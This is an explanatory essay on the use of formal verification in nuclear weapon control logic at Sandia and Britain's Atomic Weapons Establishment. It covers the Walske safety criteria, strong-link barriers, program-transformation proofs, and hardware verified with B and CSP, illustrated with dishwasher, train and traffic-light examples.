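# Formal methods in nuclear weapon software and how far they carry over to learned systems

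## What nuclear weapon control logic must guarantee and what a proof can show

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating precisely what software or digital hardware must do, and for proving that a design does it. Since the 1990s, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which is responsible for integrating American nuclear weapons, and at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment have used these techniques on control logic for weapons and other devices whose failure would be catastrophic. Other researchers have since tried them on neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data and have no written design to check against. Weapon logic is close to the best case for formal methods because the devices are small, the requirements are strict, and both the designs and the requirements are written down. How far the success can be repeated on learned systems depends on how much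 it relied on those conditions.

### Arming, fuzing, firing and use control

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Handbook 2020* (2020) defines a nuclear weapon as a device that can produce its nuclear yield only after the prescribed arming, fuzing and firing steps are complete. Arming readies the weapon, fuzing determines when it detonates, and firing sends the signal that sets off the conventional high explosive, which starts the nuclear reaction. A prearm signal must come before all three steps. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) explains that in the late 1960s this signal was the acceleration of a missile launch, and the later steps could proceed once sensors in the warhead detected it.

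The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), the order that sets safety and control requirements for American weapon designs, defines use control as the devices and procedures that must allow timely authorized use of a weapon and prevent or delay an unauthorized detonation. One example is the permissive action link, which the U.S. Air Force describes as a mechanism that blocks arming or firing until someone enters an authorized code.

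Older weapons did most of this with analog signals and mechanical switches. Epifanovskaya (2022), in *When Software Bugs Go Nuclear*, gives two reasons why newer ones rely on software. Bombers such as the B-2 communicate digitally, so the weapons they carry must too. Engineers can also fix a fault in a processor by changing a few lines of code, whereas getting a new custom chip from a secure factory can take months.

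A nuclear weapon must always work when properly commanded and must never detonate otherwise. Engineers call these the always/never requirements. They conflict because any switch added to prevent an accident can also stick and leave a dud. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* recounts that when Sandia engineers pressed for extra sensing switches on missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army objected that the switches would hurt reliability.

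### The Walske criteria and the limits of testing

In the early years, the "never" half depended on keeping the nuclear material out of the weapon until shortly before use. The sealed designs of the late 1950s ended that practice, and switches replaced it. On 24 January 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell from it. The Sandia engineer Parker Jones later concluded that the breakup and fall had damaged or activated three of one bomb's four safety mechanisms. A single low-voltage switch, set to "safe", kept the firing signal from the explosives, and Jones pointed out that shorted wires or human error had left the same kind of switch enabled on other flights. Altitude and acceleration sensors were little help because a bomb that falls by accident moves much like one dropped on purpose.

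Officials had been estimating the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation since the 1950s, without agreeing on what their figures measured. According to Weaver, some agencies estimated the chance of a nuclear yield given an accident, while others included the chance of the accident itself, and it was often unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or all of them, or to a year or a lifetime. In March 1968, two months after a B-52 carrying four nuclear weapons crashed and burned near Thule in Greenland, Carl Walske, chairman of the Pentagon's Military Liaison Committee, specified the units in a letter to the Atomic Energy Commission. The Walske criteria limit the probability of a premature nuclear detonation before the prearm signal to one in a billion per weapon lifetime in normal environments and one in a million per accident or exposure in abnormal ones. Normal environments are the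 expected conditions of storage and operation. Abnormal environments include fires, lightning and submersion, in which the weapon is expected to remain safe but not reliable.

The Department of Energy kept both figures in the order it approved on 5 August 2026. The order counts any nuclear release equal to 4 pounds of TNT or more as a nuclear detonation. It replaces "prearm signal" with "enabling input stimuli", a wider term for the inputs that operate the safety devices. A third figure limits the chance of a nuclear yield above 4 pounds to one in a million if the high explosive is set off at a single point. Formally, these figures are positions that the department's weapons agency takes into negotiations with the military over each new or refurbished design. The department also concedes in the order that the word "prevent" implies an absolute assurance that nobody can guarantee.

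Tests cannot establish such rates because they would require too many weapons. If engineers put *n* weapons through accidents and the true chance of detonation per accident is *p*, the probability that none detonates is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any *p* above one in a million, that probability has to fall below 0.05, which takes about 3 million destroyed weapons. The normal-environment figure would take about 3 billion weapon lifetimes. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) counts 32 American accidents, none with even a partial nuclear detonation. By the same formula, 32 accidents without a detonation exclude only rates above roughly 9 percent, and the evidence is weaker still because several of those accidents involved weapons without their nuclear capsule inserted.

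Wolfgang estimates that a one-in-a-million component would need tens or hundreds of thousands of test parts. That is fewer than the formula gives for 95 percent confidence, but far more than anyone would ever produce for the weapons themselves. Donnell adds that more money would not solve the problem, because accidents combine fire, impact, crushing and stray electricity in unpredictable orders, so even a long series of destructive tests samples a population that nobody can describe. Some early assumptions about that population were wrong. Designers had supposed that a short circuit to ground would turn the weapon into a dud, but later found that some short circuits could lead to more dangerous faults.

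Heat spreads through a metal part fairly smoothly, so an engineer who has tested it at two temperatures can say something sensible about those in between. Digital logic is not smooth in this way, because flipping one bit in a program may make it take a different branch. In *Formal Methods*, a Sandia report, Morris Wright, Armstrong and colleagues (2023) accept testing and simulation as sufficient for things like aerodynamics or heat transfer, but not for digital systems. The problem is the size of the state space, meaning all the states that a device could be in. Epifanovskaya borrows a textbook example of a program with four 32-bit variables, which has 2¹²⁸ possible combinations of input values. Trying them all at a thousand per second would take about 10²⁸ years.

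Tests still matter for the "always" half. Each year engineers take weapons from the stockpile, remove the nuclear explosive, fit sensors and fly them to exercise the arming, fuzing and firing functions. But Epifanovskaya notes that fitting the sensors changes the digital circuitry, so the tested unit differs from the real weapon. A second kind of test leaves the circuitry alone, but the only performance data it gives is that the warhead flew and detonated.

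### Barriers that do not depend on software

Sandia developed Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety from 1968 into the 1970s to meet the criteria. The approach relies on hardware whose behaviour engineers can predict from basic physics. Its central feature is the exclusion region, a volume inside the weapon that holds the detonators and the other parts needed for detonation. Barriers around this region keep out electrical and other energy.

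Authorized signals enter through strong links, which are mechanical switches that stay in the safe position when damage makes them fail. A strong link lets arming signals through only after it receives one particular complex pattern, the unique signal, which neither an accident nor an aircraft's ordinary wiring is likely to reproduce. In Weaver's account, a strong link that receives a wrong pattern locks permanently in the safe state.

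Fire can eventually defeat any strong link, so the weapon also has a weak link, a part it cannot detonate without. The weak link contains a material that fails permanently, disabling the weapon, at a temperature well below the one at which the strong links and barriers give way. Wolfgang compares the pair to an ice cream bar and a steel combination lock in the same fire, where the ice cream melts long before there is reason to doubt the lock.

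The required probabilities then come from multiplying the failure probabilities of switches in series. Testing can verify a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure for a single switch, which takes about 3,000 trials by the formula above. The chance that two such switches both fail is one in a million, and the chance that three all fail is one in a billion. Donnell describes the usual allocation as at least three safety subsystems, two for abnormal environments and one for normal ones.

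All of this assumes that the subsystems fail independently, which Weaver warns is harder to ensure as designs grow more complex. The combined figure is sensitive to this assumption. If one in a hundred of the first switch's failures had a cause that also defeated the second, the combined figure would be about eleven in a million.

These barriers limit what software can get wrong. Weaver states that the unique signal is not stored anywhere in the weapon until the aircraft or missile crew deliberately arms it. If so, a bug in the weapon's own logic could produce the signal before then only by chance. Epifanovskaya claims that weapons with embedded software cannot meet the Walske criteria unless engineers design the software for mathematical analysis. This looks too strong, at least for weapons with these barriers, because the criteria apply before the enabling signals arrive, and in that period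 the safety argument rests mostly on the strong links.

She is more convincing about the limits of the strong links. They do not help the weapon work on command or protect its logic from tampering during manufacture. The Department of Energy addresses these problems through digital assurance, which covers firmware, processors, application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs, chips made for one purpose) and field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs, chips whose logic engineers configure after manufacture).

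### A dishwasher, checked by hand

Sandia's engineers compare their controllers to a dishwasher. In *Dishwashers of Armageddon*, Armstrong, Evans and colleagues (2019) consider these devices ideal for formal methods because they are about that complex but must meet many complicated safety, security and reliability requirements. An imaginary dishwasher with a door, a door lock and a pump can also illustrate the field's basic terms.

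A state machine models a device as a set of states and the rules for moving between them. The door, lock and pump each have two positions, so the state space has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. The machine starts with the door open and the lock and pump off, and it has six rules.

| Event | Possible when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| User closes door | door is open | door closed |
| User opens door | door is closed and lock is off | door open |
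| User presses start | door is closed and lock is off | lock on |
| Pump starts | lock is on and pump is off | pump on |
| Pump stops | pump is on | pump off |
| Lock releases | lock is on and pump is off | lock off |

A specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a system must and must not do. For now, the specification has one requirement, that the pump is never on while the door is open. This is a safety property, a claim that something bad never happens. Two of the eight states would violate it, so a proof must establish whether the machine can reach either.

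A model checker tests the property by visiting every state the machine can reach. In the initial state, the only possible event is closing the door. With the door closed and everything else off, the user can open it again, which leads back to the initial state, or press the start button, which turns the lock on. Then either the lock releases or the pump starts. Once the pump is running, it can only stop, which leads to a state already visited. The search ends after four states. The pump is on in only one of them, and the door is closed in that state, so the property holds.

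Without the words "and lock is off" in the second rule, the same search finds a violation in four steps: the door closes, someone presses start, the pump starts, and the door opens. A tester who always waited for the end of the cycle would never see it. A model checker prints this kind of trace automatically, and Morris Wright and colleagues value such counterexamples as strong hints about what is wrong with a design or its model.

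Theorem proving reaches the same conclusion by logical steps that a computer checks, often with human guidance. The proof must show that a property holds at the start and that no rule can break it, but the original property is too weak for this. It holds when the door is closed, the pump is on and the lock is off, yet the second rule then allows the user to open the door. The machine never gets into that state, but the proof has to establish this, which it can do by proving a stronger property: whenever the pump is on, the lock is on, and whenever the lock is on, the door is closed. Both halves hold at the start because the pump and the lock are off. Opening the door requires the lock to be off, so by the first half the pump is off too, and no harm follows. Pressing start requires a closed door, starting the pump requires the lock, and releasing the lock requires a stopped pump. Closing the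 door and stopping the pump cannot break either half. Together the halves imply the original property.

This extra thought produces a proof that does not grow with the number of states. Adding a 32-bit timer to the dishwasher increases the number of states from 8 to about 34 billion. Engineers call this growth state explosion, and it quickly makes it impractical for a program to list states one by one. The same proof still holds, provided that the timer does not change the six rules.

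A liveness property is a claim that something required eventually happens, such as the lock releasing after the user presses start. The dishwasher doesn't guarantee this because its rules don't record that a wash has taken place, so the pump can start and stop forever while the lock stays on. No finite test can show this violation, because the violation is an endless run.

The "never" half of always/never corresponds roughly to safety, and the "always" half to liveness. A dud satisfies the safety property but not the liveness property. The correspondence is only rough because adding a deadline turns a liveness requirement into a safety one. If "eventually" becomes "within ten seconds", a missed deadline is a bad event at a definite moment. Sandia's *Formal Verification of High-Consequence Controls* (Armstrong, Hulette and colleagues) also uses "always/never" loosely, applying it to safety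 requirements in general, and adds that tests can confirm function but not the absence of failure.

Real controllers have too much detail to analyse in one go, so engineers use refinement, which means adding detail to a model in a way that provably keeps the properties of the simpler one. Armstrong and colleagues do this with statecharts, state-machine diagrams in which states can contain other states. They may split a state into several inner ones, as a dishwasher's "pump on" might become fill, wash and rinse, or they may add a condition to a transition, for example that the pump may start only when the water has reached 50 degrees. Every run of the new machine, with the temperature left out, is also a run of the old one, so any bad state that the old machine could not reach remains unreachable. Liveness can still be lost, because the new dishwasher never washes anything if its heater is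 broken. The Army had the same complaint about extra switches.

### What the proof is about

For weapon firmware, Morris Wright and colleagues describe a chain of such steps. An analyst translates a specification written in Word into a state machine by hand. Proofs then connect this system-level machine to a more detailed one for the device, the detailed machine to the C program, and the C program to the binary code that the processor runs. Wright and colleagues also warn that an arbitrary technique applied to an arbitrary design is "doomed to failure", so designers have to work with the proof in mind.

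The weak point is the first step, translating an English requirement into a formula, because no theorem connects the two. The trusted base is engineers' name for everything that must be right before a proof can be relied on. It includes the specification, the program that checks the proof, and the assumption that the hardware behaves as the model describes. The dishwasher proof assumes that the lock holds. If the latch snaps, the theorem is still true of the model, but the real dishwasher can spill water onto the floor.

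A proof shows that no sequence of events in the model can reach the bad state, which no amount of testing could show. But the model may misdescribe the device, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify putting the chance of that as low as Walske's one in a billion. A proof therefore does not yield such a figure. The proofs and the hardware barriers give different kinds of assurance, and neither converts easily into the other.

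### What the public record leaves out

Outsiders cannot tell how many weapons contain logic that has been through this process. The Sandia engineers write about controllers and components in general, without naming any warhead whose logic they have verified or publishing any use-control code. Morris Wright and colleagues refer to a "PRT specification" without expanding the initials. Wolfgang cautions that his diagrams are notional and do not represent any American design. The Department of Energy keeps the required delay times for use-control equipment in a classified attachment to its order.

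Anyone can check the criteria, the principles behind the barriers and the mathematics of the methods, but claims about the methods' use in actual weapons depend on the laboratory's word. The most direct claim comes from Morris Wright and colleagues, who describe in the present tense how Sandia verifies firmware for weapon components. They do not say how many components this covers, which properties were proved or what errors were found.

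## Sandia's research on provably correct program transformation in the 1990s

Sandia's published research on proving software correct dates from the mid-1990s, when its engineers were trying to apply to computers a kind of safety analysis developed around switches. *High Consequence System Surety* (Randall, 1994) describes a project that Sandia began in February 1994 to analyse safety, security, control, reliability and quality together, a combination Sandia engineers call surety. They planned to try the method first on an automated system for weighing and leak-testing a nuclear weapon component at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles American weapons.

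Such an analysis estimates a failure probability for each part and combines the results, as the strong-link designers did. Randall's team had no such estimate for software, so they usually treated a program as a "black box" and gave it a failure probability of one. Adding a program as a third barrier behind two switches therefore leaves the combined failure probability unchanged, however good the program is. Randall wrote that the team was still exploring ways to look inside the program.

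Around the start of 1995, Sandia staff surveyed methods in *A review of research and methods for producing high-consequence software*. Some limit the effects of errors. Watchdogs reset a processor that has stopped responding, and in n-version programming, separate teams write versions of the same program and their outputs are put to a vote. Others, including formal methods, reliability models, and the cleanroom process, aim to prevent or count errors. In the cleanroom process, developers review code against a specification instead of debugging it, then test it statistically. In 1996 Sandia set out a ten-year research plan in *A strategic surety roadmap for high consequence software*. *Achieving strategic surety for high consequence software* (1996) describes one track of the research, called Correctness by Design. Victor Winter, a member of Sandia's High Integrity Software group, had an idea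 of how to apply it to programs.

### Proving the rules once

Winter worked with James Boyle of Argonne National Laboratory, partly with funding from the Pentagon's missile defence organization. In *Proving Refinement Transformations for Deriving High-Assurance Software* (1996), they attributed much of the effort of proving a program correct to the gap between a specification and an efficient program. The finished code shows little of how the programmer got from one to the other, so whoever writes the proof has to reconstruct those steps. Details specific to that program then make the proof hard to reuse.

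Refinement replaces this one hard proof with several easier ones. But a person refining by hand can manage only a few steps, so each step is large and still hard to prove. Winter and Boyle had a computer carry out the steps, which allowed them to be tiny. The developer starts from a formal specification and a collection of rewrite rules, each of which replaces a fragment of text with an equally correct fragment that is closer to runnable code. Boyle's program TAMPR (Transformation Assisted Multiple Program Realization) applies the rules until the specification has become a program. People prove each rule once instead of proving the finished program directly.

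Proving each transformation rule separately is enough only if refinement is transitive and the language is monotonic. Transitivity means that if B refines A and C refines B, then C refines A. Monotonicity means that refining one part of a program never makes the whole less correct. Under these conditions, a rule proved in isolation is safe wherever it applies.

One of their rules removes a pointless test. If both branches of an if-statement are the same, the rule keeps the branch and deletes the test:

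```
if door_closed then
    pump := off
else
    pump := off;
light := on
```

becomes

```
pump := off;
light := on
```

No programmer would write the first version, but a mechanical derivation could easily produce it.

To prove the rule, Winter and Boyle treat each piece of program text as a mathematical function on the state of the computer. If the test only reads the state *s*, the original program produces *F*(*s*) whether the test is true or false, where *F* is the effect of the repeated branch. The shortened program also produces *F*(*s*), so the rule is correct.

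However, some languages allow a test to change the state. Suppose that the condition is `next_pulse()`, which reads a pulse from an input queue and removes it. The test now turns *s* into a different state *s′*, so the original program produces *F*(*s′*) while the shortened one still produces *F*(*s*). The proof fails, as it should, because deleting the test would leave an extra pulse in the queue and put every later reading off by one. Winter and Boyle give a safe version for such languages, which applies only when the program has already stored the result of the test in a variable:

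```
t := next_pulse();
if t then S else S;
```

becomes

```
t := next_pulse();
S;
```

If earlier rules have already put every test in a program into this form, the simpler rule is correct again. A rule that has been "proved once" may therefore be correct only for a particular language and only after certain other rules have run.

The rule above only tidies code, but other rules turn a mathematical description into instructions. Winter and Boyle write out a proof for one that replaces a function call, such as "*x* is the result of applying *y* + 1 to *z*", with a block that declares a new variable *y*, sets it to *z*, and sets *x* to *y* + 1. The rule requires that *y* not appear in the argument. If the argument were 2*y*, the block would compute 2*y* from the new *y*, which has no value yet, instead of the old one. A separate set of rules prevents this by renaming variables first.

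Even a rule that swaps the order of two variable declarations took some care to prove correct. The swap may give the variables different memory addresses, so the original and swapped programs can end up in states that are not strictly identical, although every name still leads to the same value. Winter and Boyle had to add an axiom that addresses do not matter.

Under their definition of correctness, the refined program must match the specification wherever the specification gives a definite result. Where it gives none, for example because it would crash or run forever, the program may do anything. If a designer forgot to specify the response to a wrong arming pattern, a correct refinement could do something dangerous when it receives one.

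TAMPR could handle derivations with many steps. When it derived its own implementation from a specification, it considered about 40 million possible rule applications and carried out more than 170,000 of them. Boyle's group had also used it on numerical problems, and reported that its programs for finding eigenvalues and solving certain differential equations ran at least as fast as handwritten ones. These results show that automatic refinement is practical, but not that the derived programs had been proved correct. Winter and Boyle do not claim that anyone had proved all the rules in these derivations, and their paper covers the proofs of only two. They wrote the longer proof by hand and left out the role of data types.

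The trusted base also includes the mathematical description of the language and TAMPR itself, which has to apply the rules as written. It also includes the ordinary compiler that translates the result. No realistic compiler had a machine-checked proof of correctness until CompCert in the 2000s.

### A train controller

The joint paper does not use a control system as an example. In later papers, Winter and other colleagues used the speed controller for Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) trains around San Francisco, because Sandia had been hired to evaluate the safety criteria for a new controller. BART wanted to run its trains about 2 minutes apart instead of 2 minutes 30 seconds. For this work Winter switched from TAMPR to his own transformation system, HATS, which *An overview of HATS* (Winter, 1999) describes as adaptable to the notation of any field.

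The fullest account of the results is in *A Survey* (de Groot, Hooman and colleagues, 2001), where Winter and Deepak Kapur describe Sandia's approach alongside three others. The aim was to show that a train never exceeds the speed limit, always stays far enough behind the train ahead to avoid hitting it if that train suddenly stops or derails, and stops at signals and stations when told to.

A train can become unable to avoid a collision long before it hits anything. In the worst case, a train going 80 miles per hour down a long 4 percent slope needs more than 3 miles and 4 minutes to stop, but two trains running 2 minutes apart at that speed are only about 2.7 miles apart. Winter and Kapur therefore call a state unsafe if it breaks a rule or if the controller can no longer guarantee that it will avoid breaking one. This definition lets them write the control algorithm in one line, which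 lists the possible accelerations, discards any that lead to an unsafe state, and chooses the largest that remains.

Working out which states are safe is much harder because it means looking ahead. Winter and Kapur reduced the work by arguing that only a derailment, an emergency stop and the shortest normal stop matter for safety. Their model described the train only at separate moments, but a speed limit also applies at every instant in between. So they extended the model to continuous time, erring on the side of caution, and proved two theorems that turn the continuous comparisons back into ones a computer can carry out.

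They then transformed the algorithm into ML, a general-purpose programming language. This version ran too slowly for real-time control, so they applied further rules to speed it up. They acknowledge that they verified only the key ones, some with a theorem prover and some by hand. So in the example closest to a real controller, not every step had a proof. They had also simplified the equations of motion. The result was much faster than the first version, though they do not report whether it was fast enough. BART had already awarded the contract for its real system, and nothing suggests that the derived controller ever ran a train.

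### Objections over cost and scale

Williams (1992) had collected the main objections to formal methods in *Formal Methods in the Development of Safety Critical Software Systems*, a report for Livermore, another American weapon laboratory. He thought practising engineers could learn to write formal specifications but would need more advanced training to write proofs. Proofs also cost more when a separate team writes them after the software is finished. Studies for Britain's Ministry of Defence had found them expensive and perhaps not mature enough for large systems. The methods were weakest on timing and concurrent processes, both of which control systems depend on.

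Williams cited counterexamples from industry. Rolls-Royce engineers who used formal specifications for nuclear reactor protection software reported no increase in cost or development time, because the extra effort at the start saved rework at the end. They traced most changes after integration to errors or ambiguities in specifications, and estimated that formal specifications and proofs could have avoided 75 percent of these. IBM wrote formal specifications for 39,000 lines of its CICS transaction software and estimated a saving of 9 percent.

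These cases are better evidence for specification than for proof. IBM did not prove that those 39,000 lines matched their specification, and the Rolls-Royce team combined some proofs with testing and other checks, so its figures can't show how much the proofs contributed. Engineers working on the shutdown system for the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada made tables of the required behavior and of what the code did, then compared them by hand. They found the technique "hard to use", partly for lack of software tools.

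Winter and Boyle answered the cost objection by arguing that developers could reuse a proved rule in many programs and so spread its cost. This is plausible, but the savings depend on how many new rules each application needs. For the train controller, Winter and Kapur had to define a new operator and prove new theorems about it, because they thought formal methods worked best when tuned to one field. Nine years after Williams's report, de Groot and colleagues still list the need for training and the difficulty of scaling up among the reasons for slow adoption, and add that a formal specification can be as long as the program itself.

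### Reliability cases

Toward the end of the decade, *Software Reliability Cases*, by Debra Herrmann of the contractor CSC and David Peercy of Sandia, proposed a different way to justify trust in software. A software reliability case is a collection of evidence that a program meets its reliability requirements. The developer starts it before development and keeps it up to date until after the software enters service. Herrmann and Peercy modelled it on the safety cases that British industries such as railways and nuclear power already had to produce.

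Each case links a claim to evidence through an argument, which may be deterministic, probabilistic or qualitative. For the claim that a dishwasher's pump never runs with the door open, the deterministic argument could be the proof from the state machine, the probabilistic one could use failure rates in trial washes, and the qualitative one could be that the developers followed an industry standard. A case can therefore include a proof and also cover matters the proof leaves out, such as known compiler faults or the competence of the staff.

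But it has no agreed way to weigh these kinds of evidence against each other. Herrmann and Peercy acknowledge a continuing dispute over whether anyone can quantify software reliability at all. The usual models predict future errors from how quickly testers found past ones, and count a catastrophic error the same as a trivial one. Tests cannot establish the rates that the strictest "never" requirements set, so a reliability case for those would have to rest mostly on its deterministic arguments, which in practice means doing the same laborious proofs.

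### A processor for use control

The clearest link from this kind of research to a weapon was the Sandia Secure Processor, a chip that runs programs written in a subset of Java (*Sandia secure processor*, 2003). Java programs normally run on a virtual machine, a program that imitates a computer, but Sandia built the virtual machine as hardware. According to Sandia LabNews' *Labs develops its first custom processor, the Sandia Secure Processor*, the chip's first application was to be a component of a permissive action link system.

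Project leader Greg Wickstrom told the paper that his team had wanted a language that "protects programmers from themselves". Department manager Tom Perea stressed that Sandia owned the design and could analyse it in any detail. One goal was to be able to prove mathematically that the processor worked correctly and securely. The equivalent of three full-time staff had worked on it for three years, and the design used only 40,000 logic elements. When the article appeared, the team was still testing the design in simulation and planned to have it made in a radiation-hardened form.

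Researchers also applied program transformation to the processor's class loader, the software that links compiled Java files together. An ordinary Java system does much of this work while the program runs, but Sandia did most of it beforehand, which made the chip simpler and faster. *An abstract class loader for the SSP and its implementation in TL* (2004) presents the core of the loader as transformations and considers how to verify it with the theorem prover ACL2, but does not report a finished proof.

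No public document appears to show that the processor was used in a fielded weapon or that Sandia completed the proofs it was designed to allow. The same is true of software derived with TAMPR or HATS. In 2016, Sandia engineers described the laboratory's past use of formal methods as limited.

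## Verified hardware controllers at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment

The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) at Aldermaston is responsible for Britain's nuclear warheads from design to disposal. Like Sandia, it designed its own processor, and its engineers claim to have finished the proof of the processor's correctness.

*Hardware Verification and Beyond*, a two-page paper by two AWE engineers in the B 2007 conference proceedings (Evans and Ifill, 2006), dates AWE's use of formal methods to the early 1990s, when computerised control systems created a need for verified hardware. No commercial processor met that need, so AWE developed the Arming System Processor, which had only three registers, separate buses for data and program, and built-in test functions. The public literature on formal methods rarely names arming components.

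### Writing hardware in B

AWE chose the B method, a way of developing software by proof. A developer describes a system as an abstract machine, which has variables, an invariant that the variables must always satisfy, and operations that change them. Each operation can have a precondition, which must hold when the operation is called. For the dishwasher, the variables would be the door, lock and pump, and the invariant would be the stronger property that made the earlier proof succeed. The developer proves the invariant in the same way, then refines the machine towards code.

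B had no way to produce a circuit. Hardware engineers usually write in a language such as VHDL, which synthesis tools turn into a chip design. AWE therefore spent a year working with B-Core, which supplied a set of B tools called the B-Toolkit, and the collaboration added a library of hardware components and a VHDL generator to the toolkit. *Using B to Specify, Verify and Design Hardware Circuits* (Sørensen, 1998) explains that the specification and every stage of the design stayed in B, and only the final implementation used VHDL and its synthesis tools. *The use of B to specify, design and verify hardware* (Ifill, Sorensen and Schneider, 2001) documents the approach, which AWE called B-VHDL.

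According to Evans and Ifill, AWE formally verified the Arming System Processor in this way. They do not say which properties the proof covered or whether the chip went into a weapon, and for the details they cite a technical report that Sørensen wrote for AWE in 1998. AWE also used B-VHDL to show that an example pipelined processor had no hazards. Such a processor starts one instruction before finishing the last, so a hazard can arise when an instruction reads a value that an earlier one has not yet written.

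AWE's engineers knew VHDL but had no experience of formal methods, so the B specifications copied the structure of a VHDL program to win them over. But a VHDL-like specification has to describe what happens on each tick of the clock, whereas early in a project designers want to settle what the device should do and leave clock-level detail for later. Evans and Ifill found such models very difficult to build and to step through.

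### Adding control to B

AWE then looked for a more abstract starting point. Handel-C, a programming language that resembles C and compiles to FPGAs, lets engineers write programs without mentioning the clock. But Handel-C programs run many operations in parallel, and B has no convenient way to describe this. CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a formal language for describing how processes interact through shared events, was the obvious notation to combine with B, but Evans and Ifill thought it unreasonable to expect the engineers to learn a second formal notation.

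Ifill and Schneider (2007) proposed in *A Step Towards Refining and Translating B Control Annotations to Handel-C* that engineers add short notes to B operations to show which operation may come next. In the dishwasher, a note on "pump stops" could list "lock releases" as a permitted next operation. To justify the note, the engineer proves that the precondition for releasing the lock (the door is locked and the pump is stopped) holds whenever the pump has just stopped. It does, because the invariant guarantees that the door is locked while the pump runs, and stopping the pump does not change the lock. These proofs are about as hard as ordinary B proofs. Someone else can later write the full controller in CSP and check it against the notes without going back to the B machine.

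AWE funded a three-year project at the University of Surrey that used CSP to control the order of events and B to handle the data. *Experiments in Translating CSP‖B to Handel-C* (Schneider, Treharne and colleagues, 2008) describes translating small models of this kind into Handel-C. In one model, a process writes incoming values to a memory cell while another reads them out. The CSP model allows the two to run at different speeds, so a value could be lost or read twice. In Handel-C, both run in step with a clock that the model does not include, so each new value comes out once, as the designers wanted.

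In slides on the project, the team reported that its hardware components had behaved as intended the first time. The team was still translating the models by hand, and its refinements of timing and interfaces still needed formal justification. The slides give AWE's timescale as 15 years from inception to production and describe the work as fundamental research early in that period.

### A traffic-light controller

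Evans (2010), in *Integrating Formal Methods with Informal Digital Hardware Development*, describes a project in which AWE's hardware engineers wrote VHDL for an embedded controller in their usual informal way, and the formal-methods staff then had to prove that it met a set of informal requirements. He demonstrates the method on traffic lights at the junction of a major and a minor road, and does not describe the AWE controller.

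The traffic-light controller has eight states. It starts with both roads on red, takes the major road through "ready" (red and yellow together), "go" and "end", passes through "swap", and then does the same for the minor road. The VHDL consists of seven processes, small programs that run side by side and communicate through signals. One sets the lights and proposes the next state. Another moves the controller to that state when the clock signal rises, or back to both red if someone has pressed reset. Two more count clock ticks while a yellow or a green light is on. The last three each read one binary digit of a count to decide whether a phase has lasted long enough. For example, the "ready" phase depends on the middle digit of the three-digit yellow count, which first becomes 1 at a count of two.

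Evans wrote the requirement in CSP, based on everyday experience of British traffic lights. In simplified form, the part for the major road's "ready" phase looks like this:

```
READY(0) = turn_green -> GO(max_green)
READY(n) = tock -> READY(n-1)
```

The event `tock` marks the passage of time. When the process has counted down to zero, the light turns green and the process for the green phase takes over with its own countdown.

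To compare the VHDL with this, he had to translate it into CSP too, and the main difficulty was the way VHDL handles signals. A VHDL simulation alternates between two phases. First, all the active processes run, reading the current signal values and proposing new ones. Then the new values all take effect at once, and a process runs again only if one of its trigger signals has changed. Two processes can swap the values of two signals without a temporary copy because both read the old values.

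Evans used B because its notation is close to VHDL. Each signal became two B variables, one for its current value and one for its next value, and each VHDL process became an operation that reads current values and writes next ones. Another operation, `dd`, copies all the next values into the current ones at once and identifies which have changed. CSP processes call these operations in the right order, and none can take part in `dd` until all are ready, which reproduces the two phases.

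The yellow count runs from 0 to 7. In hardware, a three-digit binary counter that goes past 7 wraps round to 0. Evans could have modelled this, but he gave the B operation a precondition that forbids adding 1 to 7, so any overflow counts as an error. He did the same for the green count, which runs from 0 to 127.

He wanted to use FDR, which checks models written in CSP but cannot read B, so he moved the B variables into the CSP processes as parameters, a step called lifting. A broken precondition became divergence, which in CSP means the process may do anything.

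### Why the first model overwhelmed FDR

The lifted model was correct but unusable, because FDR could not load it. The event `dd` carries the value of every signal, but each process determines only one or a few of them. The yellow counter, for example, sets its own count but has to allow any combination of values for the other signals. FDR works out each process's possible events before combining the processes, so it tried to list every combination of values for `dd`, although hardly any could occur once the processes ran together.

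Evans does not say how many combinations there were, but his definitions allow an estimate. `dd` initially carries 16 values, including the two counts, which allows 2²⁸ (about 268 million) combinations if every simple signal is either 0 or 1. The controller itself is tiny by comparison. This form of state explosion comes from the way the tool builds the model, not from the design.

His solution was to merge processes. He first rewrote each one as a list of cases. The process that updates the state became:

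| Has the clock changed? | Clock | Reset | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 1 | 1 | both red |
| yes | 1 | 0 | the proposed next state |
| yes | 0 | either | no change |
| no | either | either | no change |

Lists in this form are easy to combine. Evans merged the state process with the counters and the delay processes, leaving two processes instead of seven. The merged process determines six values by itself, and if any of its parts diverges, the whole diverges. Nothing outside it uses the two counts any more, so `dd` no longer has to include them. By the same estimate, this divides the number of combinations by 1,024, to about 262,000.

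Evans argues that the method scales because engineers can repeat the merging as often as needed, but one example with two final processes is weak evidence for this. Merging moves the counts inside a larger process, which then has up to about 131,000 combinations of its own values to track. Merging everything would recreate the single large state machine that the separate processes were meant to avoid. Evans thought that ProB, a model checker that works out possibilities only as it needs them, would handle this problem better, but at the time it could not do all the kinds of check he wanted.

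### What passed

Evans translated the relevant `dd` events into the vocabulary of the specification. For example, one combination of signals became "both red to major red and yellow". He hid the other events and used FDR to check whether the controller refined the specification.

The first check used traces, the sequences of visible events a process can perform. The controller passed, so it never performs a sequence of events the specification forbids. A controller that did nothing would also pass, just as a weapon that cannot detonate satisfies every safety property. Evans therefore repeated the check with failures, which also record the events a process can refuse at each point. A controller that stopped permanently on red would fail this check. The traffic-light controller passed, and Evans concludes that it is as live as its specification.

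However, none of the three checks would detect an endless run of hidden simulation cycles. CSP's failures model considers a process only when it has no hidden event left to perform, so it overlooks one that performs hidden events forever. Evans's third check looked for endless behaviour, but he ran it with every event visible so that only a counter overflow could make it fail. It passed, which shows that neither counter ever tries to go past its limit.

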